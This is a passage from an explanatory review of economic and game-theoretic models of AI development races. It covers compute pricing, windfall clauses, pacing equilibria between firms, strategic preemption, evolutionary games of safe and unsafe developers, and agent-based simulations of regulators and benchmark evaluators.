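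Bueno de Mesquita adds that this may explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them at once. Their behaviour is also consistent with other explanations, such as a wish to burden smaller competitors.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Their effect on the risk of doom also depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more resources reduce the risk because firms can devote more to safety, but above it they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make doom more likely in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

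Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that two other policies can lead competitors to slow down in some circumstances. One is for a firm to commit to a slower, safer approach, and the other is a cautious public project. Both work only if rivals believe that the cautious party will not speed up later.

The fixed pool of resources makes the effect of fragmentation easy to isolate, but it limits the policy conclusions the model can support. A merger between two existing laboratories closely resembles what the model describes. The entry of a new company with its own investors does not, because it increases total resources as well as fragmentation.

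### Changing the price of computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at a lever that governments and cloud companies already have, the price of computing power. Developers buy as much as they like and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends X on performance and Y on safety, it obtains

performance p = B·X^β and safety s = A·Y^α·p^(−θ).

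Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or 80 percent. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

A lower price lets developers buy more of both X and Y. If a developer doubles both, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − βθ). For example, if α = β = 0.5 and a system is 80 percent likely to be safe, doubling both lowers that probability to 74 percent when θ = 2 and raises it to 83 percent when θ = 0.5. Identical developers therefore become safer when computing power gets more expensive only if θ is greater than α/β. If θ is smaller, a tax on chips would make them less safe.

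Researchers have run many experiments measuring how performance improves with computing power. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on safety, and they assume it follows a similar pattern. Without a good estimate of θ, a government cannot tell from this model whether to raise or lower the price. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also doubt that restricting resources always helps, but in their model, whether it helps depends on the number of firms.

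The government could also subsidise one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, competitors can no longer keep up, so the subsidised developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety, and the probability of disaster approaches zero. This result follows from the assumption that the prize for winning is fixed. If a better or earlier AI were worth more in itself, the developer would have a reason to keep improving performance even without serious competition.

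A moderate subsidy can be worse than none, because it may intensify the race without ending it. If higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve, helping the weaker developer catch up is especially risky, since both developers then put less effort into safety. Catching up carries a similar danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a risky technology. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up.

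Supporting the more careful developer can backfire, because its rival may cut precautions by more than the careful developer can make up for. Jensen and colleagues find that it is better to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve if the two disagree strongly and only the winner can cause a disaster. This does not hold in general if every developer can cause one. If one developer is more careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise its rival, which then feels less pressure to cut corners.

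Unlike payments for safety work alone, these subsidies lower the price of all computing power, so developers can spend the savings on performance. Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of their claims mathematically, so they tested them by solving the model for many combinations of parameters. The claims may not hold for some combinations they did not try.

### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by AI developers to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the Oxford model, so the winner donates a share τ of the prize. A number w between 0 and 1 measures how much firms dislike the donations. At 0 they value the donated money as much as their own winnings, and at 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

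A safe win is now worth 1 − τw to the winner. Losing costs a firm less than before, because part of the prize goes to causes that it also values. The firms behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

instead of e. Take the case with two firms, µ = 1, e = 0.5 and public capabilities, where the risk was 42 percent. If w = 0.4 and the winner gives away half the prize, the effective enmity falls to 0.31 and the risk to 28 percent. If it gives away everything, enmity and risk both fall to zero.

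Firms can also gain from the clause. Without it, each firm expects a payoff of 0.44, because disasters are common and a loser gets only half the value of a safe win. With a full pledge, each expects 0.6. Before they know their capabilities, both firms would accept a full pledge for any w up to 0.56, even if they liked the donations slightly less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more to gain from joining when the race is more dangerous.

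In the Oxford model, the risk disappears because firms hurry only to beat a rival. Once they no longer mind losing, they choose complete safety, since delay does them no harm. Real companies would still have some reason to hurry, because their investors want returns soon. The winner must also be able to share the prize, and profits are easier to share than a military advantage.

Bova and colleagues propose a contract that takes effect only once all competitors have signed, so that no firm is bound while others race for the whole prize. A single developer, perhaps in another country, could prevent the contract from ever taking effect by refusing to sign.

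A firm may also change its mind about the pledge when it discovers that it is ahead. Bova and colleagues' own formulas show that such a firm wouldn't always prefer the original clause to none, although they argue that it would. In the example, a leader keeps 0.6 under a full pledge. Without the clause it would get 2∆, which is more than 0.6 if its lead is above 0.3. This happens in 49 percent of races. If leaders left in all these cases, the risk would still be only about 5 percent, because a leader that far ahead takes many precautions anyway.

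Renegotiation could keep some of these leaders in the agreement. A pledge of 29 percent is just enough to make complete safety the best choice for a firm with a lead of 0.4, which would get 0.88 with that pledge and 0.8 without a clause. The pledge still has to bind the firm after it wins, and Bova and colleagues concede that the windfall might make the firm powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

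## Models in which rivals react to each other over time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the call for pacing in September 2026, and the heads of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon supported him. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. In January, Hassabis had said that he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei had agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they ask when firms that care only about profit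 would slow down without a government making them.

The outcome depends on how each firm responds to the other's choices, which a model with a single choice leaves out. RAND's repeated game lets countries respond to each other, but every round starts from the same conditions, so neither country can build up a lead and safety never improves. In a model where conditions change over time, a firm can pause, resume or catch up, and waiting can make the technology safer.

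### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms' speeds range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions' preparedness, rises by g units a year whatever the firms do, where g is between 0 and 1.

A disaster can occur only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. Both firms then face the same hazard (the rate at which a disaster occurs), which can rise as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Since only the leader's capability affects the hazard, the follower can catch up without adding to the danger. A pause does not end the danger at once, because systems above the threshold remain hazardous until safety catches up with them.

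A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

Each firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

### When racing and pacing pay the same

Suppose that the two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If they pace, both advance at speed g and face no danger. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β), so the present value of all future profits, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

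1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but they now face a hazard h. For simplicity, let h be the same at any distance above the threshold. It then reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, and racing is worth

1 / (r + h − (α − β)).

The two values are equal when

h = (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side of the condition is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. If α − β = 0.10 a year, g = 0.6 and r = 0.12, profits grow by 10 percent a year under racing and 6 percent under pacing, so the firms are indifferent at a hazard of 4 percent a year. Both paths are then worth 16.7 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 25 times current annual profit if the hazard is 2 percent, and 10 times if it is 8 percent. The discount rate affects both values but does not appear in the condition.

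This calculation compares two outcomes in which the firms behave alike. It does not show that a firm would choose to pace, since that also depends on what it would gain or lose by acting differently from its rival.

### Three levels of hazard

Fudenberg and Koh mostly look for a Markov perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each firm's plan is its best one from every position, and the firm's speed depends only on the current position (the two capabilities and the safety threshold), not on how the firms got there.

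The analysis focuses on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance as it rises. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold before pausing.

Whether these strategies form an equilibrium depends on both α and α − β. The percentages in the table use α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, with g still at 0.6.

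| Constant hazard above the threshold | Can both firms race forever? | Can both firms pace forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 4% | Yes | No |
| From there to (1 − g)α, or 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α, or 10% | No | Yes |

The upper limit comes from the case of a leader whose rival always races. If both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but avoids some of the damage from its rival's growth. A leader that slows down alone avoids none of that damage, so it loses (1 − g)α, or 10 percent a year instead of 4. At a hazard between these figures, both firms would rather slow down together than race together, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to keep racing.

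In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing such a rival paces until the rival catches up, then races again, and earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. If α and β were 0.50 and 0.40, the lower limit would still be 4 percent but the upper limit would rise to 20 percent, so fiercer rivalry makes it easier for the firms to get stuck in a race that both dislike.

An agreement could help in the middle range by assuring each firm that the other will slow down. Below 4 percent, it would not help, because both firms earn more by racing. No strategy can sustain permanent pacing there, not even a threat to race forever if the other firm speeds up, because a firm can always secure at least the racing payoff by racing. A government, or anyone else who also counts the harm to others, might still want both firms to slow down.

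Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms forgo less growth. At g = 0.8, the limits fall to 2 and 5 percent. More patient firms are also more inclined to pace if the hazard rises with distance, since the greatest danger then comes later in the race.

Safety progress is exogenous in the model, so the firms cannot influence it. But pacing could slow safety progress if researchers need the newest AI systems for their work. If pacing reduced g from 0.6 to 0.3, the firms would forgo 7 percent growth a year, and a hazard of 5 percent would no longer be enough to make them pace. On the other hand, firms that could spend money on safety research might raise g, which would reduce the growth they forgo by pacing. The model also has only two firms, with the same maximum speed and profit function, so it does not show whether the firms would still pace if a third entered.

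### Pausing too late

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may start so far ahead of safety that they would rather keep racing. With a hazard of 8 percent and the other numbers as before, two firms that are level with each other will wait for safety to catch up only if the wait is less than about 4.2 years. Waiting that long carries a 29 percent chance of disaster, because their existing systems stay above the threshold. If the wait would be longer, they race forever. Two firms that start at the threshold and race would pass the 4.2-year limit after a little over six years.

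Another reason for a leader not to pause is that the pacing strategy requires it to let its rival catch up. When the hazard rises with distance, the leader sometimes does better by racing a little further before it waits. If safety is far behind, the leader does not wait at all.

These results support starting early, but the six-year figure is not a reliable deadline, because nobody has measured the hazard or the rate of safety progress on this scale.

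### Seeing what a rival is doing

AI companies develop systems internally before they release them. In Fudenberg and Koh's variant with hidden capabilities, a new capability stays secret for L years and then starts to generate profit and risk. A firm that races during this time gains a lead of L(1 − g), which its rival can no longer close.

With α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, pacing is sustainable for lags of up to 2.8 years at a hazard of 5 percent, and almost 15 years at 8 percent. Raising α and β to 0.50 and 0.40 makes a lead worth more, which reduces the limit at a 5 percent hazard to about one year. A lag of several months would therefore matter mainly where the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing attractive, or where rivalry is fierce.

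Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. They mention METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Their model may understate the case for outside tracking, because it treats a system as harmless until release. METR published a report in May 2026 on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

*Racing to Ruin* is less favourable to transparency. In this model, a firm that stops can never resume. Only further development is dangerous, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, no equilibrium takes development past the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had stopped at the same level. In one numerical example, two competing firms can go as far as 3.5 units, while a firm whose rival never left the starting point would stop at 1.9.

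If firms take a long time to learn that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would fall behind while its rival kept adding to the danger. Faster detection removes this equilibrium, but each firm would still prefer that the other stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race forever. Faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation. This temptation can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, which returns only when detection becomes faster still. The option to resume would probably weaken the temptation,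 since a firm that stopped first could start again if its rival did not follow.

Openness can raise risk here too, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Outside evaluators are therefore better suited to firms that already pace themselves and want to detect cheating than to firms that do not yet trust each other to stop.

### Launching out of fear

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, argues that the size of a shared disaster does nothing to deter a race once it has begun. Two states decide when to launch AGI. The chance that a launch is safe is

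q = 1 − e^(−kτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research and k the rate at which it makes progress. With k = 0.1 a year, q is 50 percent after about 7 years and 75 percent after about 14, so both states have a reason to wait.

Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of launching it and D the loss to each state from a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the state that launches expects qV − (1 − q)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − q)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both expressions. Launching first is therefore better than coming second whenever V is above I/q, however large D is. But a launch has a positive expected value only if V is above

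(I + (1 − q)D) / q.

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a state launches even though it expects to lose by doing so. With q = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, the region runs from V = 2 to V = 12. If D rises to 100, it runs from V = 2 to V = 102. At V = 10 and D = 10, a state expects −1 if it launches and −5 if it lets its rival launch.

This comparison leaves out the possibility that both states wait. After another seven years of safety research, the launching state would expect 4 and the other −2.5. A state with an even chance of being first would then expect 0.75 (ignoring discounting), which is better than the −1 from launching now. Fear of pre-emption rules out waiting only if each state believes its rival is about to launch. Tan assumes this and argues it is realistic once a race is under way. He also acknowledges that the thresholds come from a static comparison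 of payoffs at the moment of launch. So although the model is set in continuous time, its main result doesn't depend on how the rivals react to each other.

The same cancellation occurs in RAND's game, where a country that faces an accelerating rival bears the cost c whatever it does. It does not occur in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because a leader that slows down reduces the hazard for both firms. A high enough hazard can therefore stop a leader from racing even if its rival never slows down.

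Tan lists three limits of the model: it has two symmetric players, safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and both players lose the same amount in a disaster. He expects the cancellation to hold with more players. It would also hold if the players lost different amounts, because each player compares two payoffs that both include its own loss.

Differences in safety matter much more. Suppose a state believes its own launch would be 60 percent safe and its rival's only 50 percent. With D = 10, launching first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 1, which covers the cost of the launch, so it would launch even if AGI had no other value. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so a non-fatal accident that made states more afraid of AGI could speed up the race. But if a state thinks its rival's launch would be safer, a larger D is a reason to let the rival go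 first.

Tan recommends changing the payoffs. A state or company could post collateral before a launch and forfeit it for launching without independent safety certification. For the players to choose what is best for them jointly, the collateral would have to be 2D, which he concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe. Sharing the prize could have the same effect, but in the example the loser would have to receive about 45 percent of it. Tan also values inspections while both states are far from AGI. When AGI is close, however, a state that sees its rival about to launch may launch an unsafe system first.

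### Laggards that gamble

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, lets states weigh waiting against launching. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between the states, which is less than 1. Where the model has several equilibria, the paper reports the one with the lowest risk.

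Its most surprising result is that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version available carries a 22 percent risk of disaster per use, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use the weaker version. The race then ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time. If researchers cut the risk per use to 15 percent, both states immediately use their most powerful version, and the race ends in disaster about 16 percent of the time.

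This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that safety progress favours pacing, because the two concern different kinds of progress. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a higher g lets firms advance faster without danger, whereas a lower hazard above the threshold makes racing more attractive. In the earlier example, reducing the hazard from 5 to 3 percent would make permanent pacing impossible, and ten years of racing would carry a 26 percent chance of disaster.

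The models differ more over the danger from a laggard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can race to catch up without adding to the hazard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can cause a disaster itself, and will take that risk if enmity is high and its weaker technology has a good chance of winning. Once it catches up, it can use technology of the same power more safely, so a close race may be less dangerous than one with a clear leader. This requires that a state can win from behind, because a laggard would have less reason to take the risk if the leader's advantage were decisive.

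Stafford and colleagues found that their main results also hold with more than two states or with disasters that harm only the state responsible, and are largely similar if no level of knowledge is completely safe. But the rate of progress remains fixed and research costs nothing, so a state cannot respond to a rival by working harder or give up because the race has become too expensive.

Stafford and colleagues caution other countries against helping a dangerous laggard catch up or helping the leader pull further ahead, although the results might seem to support doing so. They suggest that it may be better to reduce enmity, which never increases the lowest achievable risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a related model and finds that a leader can sometimes avoid a race by sharing other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the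 dangerous technology.

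## Simulated populations of developers and regulators

In the models described so far, states and firms choose by reasoning about what their rivals will do. Real companies often just copy whatever seems to be working for a competitor, and evolutionary games model this behaviour. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents one such game, which several later studies of AI races build on.

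### Safe and unsafe developers

Two developers, drawn from a larger population, race to complete W development steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays c per round for precautions. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers who finish together share it. In each round, the two also divide a smaller benefit b from selling intermediate products, in proportion to their speeds. An unsafe developer is found out with probability f in any round, and then sells nothing that round.

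A developer that ignores safety throughout the race has a probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, while a safe rival loses nothing.

The table below gives a developer's average payoff per round. Winning alone is worth sB/W per round to an unsafe developer, because it collects the prize after fewer rounds.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
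|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | (1 − f)b/(s + 1) + fb − c |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p)[sB/W + (1 − f)sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p)[sB/(2W) + (1 − f²)b/2] |

In one of the paper's main settings, a developer that takes safety precautions needs 100 rounds to reach a prize of 10,000. The two developers also compete for a benefit of 4 in each round. Precautions cost 1 per round. A developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast, but has a 50 percent chance each round of being found out and losing that round's benefit. If skipping precautions also carries a 60 percent risk of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains, two safe developers average 51 per round each and two unsafe ones average 30.6. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe developer averages 60.5 and the safe one 1.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer earns more by skipping precautions whatever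 the other does, yet both earn more if both take them.

### How a strategy spreads

From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff with that of another developer chosen at random. It copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(other's payoff − own payoff))),

where β measures how strongly success influences imitation. At β = 0, the decision is a coin toss. At a high β, developers nearly always copy a more successful rival and almost never a less successful one.

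In a population of 100 developers, half of them safe, with β = 0.1 and the payoffs above, unsafe developers have an average payoff of 45.7 and safe ones 26.2. A safe developer that looks at an unsafe one therefore has an 88 percent chance of switching, while an unsafe developer that looks at a safe one has a 12 percent chance, so unsafe play will probably take over.

Developers also occasionally try a different strategy at random, so the losing strategy can return. Han and colleagues assume that this is rare, which means that at almost any time all developers use the same strategy. They can then calculate how much of the time, over the long run, the population uses each strategy, without simulating individual developers.

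### Two thresholds

If the prize is large compared with the benefits of each round, b and c hardly matter. After dividing the remaining payoffs by B/W, a safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p)s against a safe rival and (1 − p)s/2 against an unsafe one.

Developers are better off if all of them are safe when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which gives

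p > 1 − 1/s.

This does not guarantee that safe play will spread. In an evenly split population, developers meet both kinds of rival about equally often, so safe play earns more only if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2. This gives

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Game theorists call the strategy that wins this second comparison risk-dominant. Both formulas match those in the paper. At s = 1.5 the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and using the full payoffs in the table lowers the upper one to 77 percent.

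Regulation can help between the thresholds, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. At p = 60 percent, a rule that made everyone safe would raise the average payoff from 30.6 to 51. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in most of this zone, but it becomes a coordination game when p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent. A developer then does better by being safe if its rival is safe, but a safe developer does so badly against an unsafe rival that unsafe play still spreads.

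When p is above 78 percent, developers tend to become safe without regulation. When it is below 33 percent, unsafe play spreads and earns developers more. At p = 20 percent, unsafe developers earn an average payoff of 61.2, and a rule that made them all safe would reduce that by 17 percent. Han and colleagues therefore warn against imposing regulation without knowing which zone a race is in.

That warning depends heavily on how they measure welfare. They use the developers' average payoff, which leaves out users and the public. They also count payoffs per round, so winning a prize sooner makes it worth more. Over the whole race, two unsafe developers share the same prize B as two safe ones, but risk losing it in a disaster. If welfare were measured by total payoffs and precautions cost almost nothing, safety would be better for developers at any p above zero. Counting per round makes sense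 if a new race begins whenever one ends, but makes less sense for a prize that can be won only once.

Han and colleagues also test a version in which the unsafe developer's disaster destroys some or all of its safe rival's earnings. The two thresholds stay the same, because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival has almost nothing to lose in a race for a large prize. This version still omits harm to anyone outside the race. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, argue that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. That is plausible for a faulty product, but not for the shared catastrophes in most of the earlier models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a 15 percent risk, a level at which Han and colleagues see no need for regulation, but a disaster in that model harms both states. If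 disasters harm outsiders, society gains from precautions at a lower p than developers do.

The dilemma zone also grows with the number of developers. With N of them, the lower threshold is unchanged, but the upper one becomes

1 − 1 / (s·N·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

For five developers and s = 1.5, this is 94 percent. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to deprive all the safe developers of the prize.

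### When the prize is far away

If the race takes a million steps, the prize of 10,000 adds only about 0.01 per round, and the developers compete mainly for intermediate sales. With the other numbers unchanged, two safe developers each earn about 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn about 1.5(1 − p), so unsafe play is again better for the developers as a group when p is below 33 percent.

But safe play now prevails even there. A safe developer makes all the sales whenever its rival's unsafe conduct is discovered, so it earns 1.8 against an unsafe rival. In an evenly split population it averages 1.4, while an unsafe developer averages at most 1.35. Han and colleagues conclude that a government may need to encourage risk-taking in long races, for instance by monitoring less. Skipping precautions is so attractive in this example because they cost a developer half of its normal sales revenue.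 If c were 0.25 instead of 1, two safe developers would earn 1.75 each and unsafe play would never be better for the group.

The right policy can therefore reverse depending on whether the prize is near or far. Han and colleagues say that a regulator needs to know only which case applies, not an exact date, but even that is hard to determine when experts disagree by decades.

### Developers on a network

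In the basic game, any developer can meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead place up to about a thousand developers on a network, where each races only against its neighbours. Each developer adds up its payoffs from these races and may copy a neighbour's strategy. The results come from simulating each developer individually, unlike Han and colleagues' main results.

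On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely change. On a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe play becomes much less common in short races. Regulation is then needed over a smaller range of risks, but still in part of the dilemma zone. In long races, scale-free networks lead to more risk-taking, including in some cases where the developers would be better off with safety.

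Hubs favour safety in a short race, probably because of how their payoffs change when neighbours copy them. An unsafe hub does very well against safe neighbours, but its payoff from each race halves once they copy it. A safe hub gains when its neighbours copy it, because it then shares prizes it would otherwise lose.

The effect nearly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links. A hub's influence therefore comes from collecting a separate payoff in every race. Separate payoffs might describe a company that sells in many markets, but a prize that only one company can win would not multiply with the number of rivals. The network also has no hubs if a handful of frontier laboratories all compete with one another.

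Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some of the best-connected developers permanently safe, as a regulator might by concentrating on the most influential companies. In short races, this greatly reduces unsafe play when p is 50 percent. When p is 10 percent and speed is better for the developers, it slows the others only gradually. In long races, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub of a network of a thousand is usually enough to make everyone safe, whether or not safety is better for the group.

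### Sanctions, pledges and users

Suppose a regulator takes a share z of whatever an unsafe developer earns. In a short race between two developers, safe play then prevails if

(1 − p)(1 − z) < 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5 and p = 60 percent, the penalty has to exceed 44 percent of earnings. With p = 20 percent, it has to exceed 72 percent, and a penalty that works causes the 17 percent loss calculated above.

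*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes a way around this problem. Developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only those who sign and then break it face sanctions. In the model, this produces good outcomes in every short-race scenario the paper considers, whereas penalties on all risk-taking sometimes do harm. Developers can stay out of the agreement when speed is worth the risk to them, but if other people bear the risk, developers would stay out too often.

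Other versions add users. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, let users choose whether to trust AI systems, and regard discerning users as vital to effective regulation. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking less often on what an AI company does. Checking takes effort, so users are tempted to stop. If they trust fully, companies that change their strategies to extract more value can shift growing risks onto them. Easier ways to check, such as published test results, could help users monitor companies.

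These games usually represent a regulator as a number, such as f or z. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) objects that Han, Cimpeanu and their colleagues never explain who would pay for a regulator or give it authority in a world without a central government. Kapelko proposes a broker that helps laboratories share computing power and data, charges them for the extra danger this causes, and spends the money on safety research. The laboratories would join voluntarily because cooperation is profitable. But by Kapelko's analysis, the scheme fails if too much of the research it funds also makes AI more capable.

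### Building a fuller agent-based model

An agent-based model can represent the regulator as an agent that observes events and reacts to them. The modeller has to specify each agent's decision rules, its state (what it knows and owns), when it acts, and which parts of the model are random. The example below has five laboratories and one regulator, and its numbers are invented.

At the start, every laboratory has a capability of 10. The laboratories devote 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of their effort to safety, a share called x. The regulator inspects each laboratory with probability q, which starts at 20 percent. The computer then repeats these steps for 40 quarters:

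1. Add 1 − x to each laboratory's capability.
2. Draw a random number for each laboratory to decide whether it has an incident. The probability is 0.1 × (1 − x).
3. Divide 100 units of revenue among the laboratories in proportion to capability, then halve the revenue of any that had an incident.
4. Draw another random number for each laboratory to decide whether the regulator inspects it. If it does, and x is below 30 percent, fine the laboratory 10 units.
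5. Pick two laboratories at random. The first copies the second's x with the probability given by the imitation formula, using their profits from this quarter.
6. If any laboratory had an incident, raise q by 10 percentage points. Otherwise lower it by 4. Keep q between 10 and 100 percent.
7. Record the incidents, the capabilities, the safety shares and q.

In the first quarter, the least careful laboratory earns 20.4 before incidents and fines, and the most careful earns 19.6. An expected fine of 2 more than cancels that advantage, so imitation at first favours caution. But capability accumulates, so if no laboratory changed its x and q stayed at 20 percent, the least careful laboratory would catch up in the fourth quarter. By the twentieth, it would expect to earn about 4 units more per quarter than the most careful, even after fines and incidents. A careful laboratory that copied it then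 would start to incur fines without gaining its accumulated lead in capability.

The regulator's rule creates a feedback loop between safety effort and q. If all five laboratories devote 10 percent of their effort to safety, there is a 38 percent chance of at least one incident per quarter, and q tends to rise. At 50 percent, the chance is 23 percent and q tends to fall, which again weakens the incentive to be careful. The order of the steps also matters, because moving step 6 before step 4 would let the regulator respond to an incident in the same quarter.

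Each run of a simulation shows only one possible history. An early incident may lead to more inspections while the laboratories are still close in capability, whereas a quiet first year may let the fastest one pull ahead. The modeller therefore repeats the simulation with different random numbers, perhaps a thousand times with fines and a thousand without. If half of the runs produce a given result, the margin of error on that share is about 10 percentage points after 100 runs and 3 after 1,000. More runs reduce this margin but do not correct errors in the model's rules.

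### Documenting the model

A verbal summary of a simulation often leaves out details that affect the results, such as the order of the steps. Modellers therefore use a standard format called ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details), which is meant to let someone else rebuild the model from the written description. Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced it for ecological models in 2006 and revised it in 2010 and 2020. The table below applies its seven elements to the example.

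| ODD element | Five-laboratory model |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | Compare incidents with and without fines; no real-world pattern yet to test the model against |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Five laboratories with capability, x and profit; one regulator with q; 40 quarters |
| Process overview and scheduling | The seven steps, in order |
| Design concepts | Laboratories see each other's profits and learn by imitation; chance affects incidents, inspections and who compares with whom |
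| Initialization | Capability 10, x from 10 to 50 percent, q 20 percent |
| Input data | None |
| Submodels | Formulas for incidents, revenue, fines and imitation |

The entries for patterns and input data show that nothing ties the example to real laboratories. An ODD description makes such gaps easy to spot, but a well-documented model can still be wrong. Documentation is harder when a language model makes the agents' decisions, because the decision rule then includes the exact prompt, the settings and the version of the language model.

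### Simulations of AI governance so far

Few agent-based models of AI governance have produced results. By early October 2026, at least three had: *Beyond Private or Public*, which simulates a market for language models, and two from the previous three months. None of them simulates laboratories racing towards a capability that could cause a global catastrophe.

The count would be higher if it included every evolutionary game run on a computer. The researchers behind the race game describe it as a simulation with "virtual agents" in an article for The Conversation. But the agents in these games differ only in their strategy and, on a network, their position. They have no budgets, customers or memories, and the regulator does not react to them. Cimpeanu and colleagues' network study comes closest to an agent-based model because it follows each developer separately.

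*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed of the three models. The model has six AI providers, an evaluator that runs benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each provider has a skill level in each of six areas, such as coding and safety, and no other agent can see these levels directly. In each of 40 monthly rounds, providers divide their budgets between research, safety and product development. The evaluator then publishes scores, incidents occur at random and the media outlet reports on them. Consumers, the regulator and funders respond in that order, and any new funding or regulation takes effect in the next round.

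Dave and colleagues ask whether evaluators should keep test questions and their weighting private so that providers cannot tailor their systems to them. They measure the gap between a provider's published score and how well it serves the consumers whose needs the benchmark best matches. Private tests narrow this gap on most benchmarks. They widen it on a few because they also change which skills earn credit, so an evaluator can make a benchmark harder to game and its scores more misleading.

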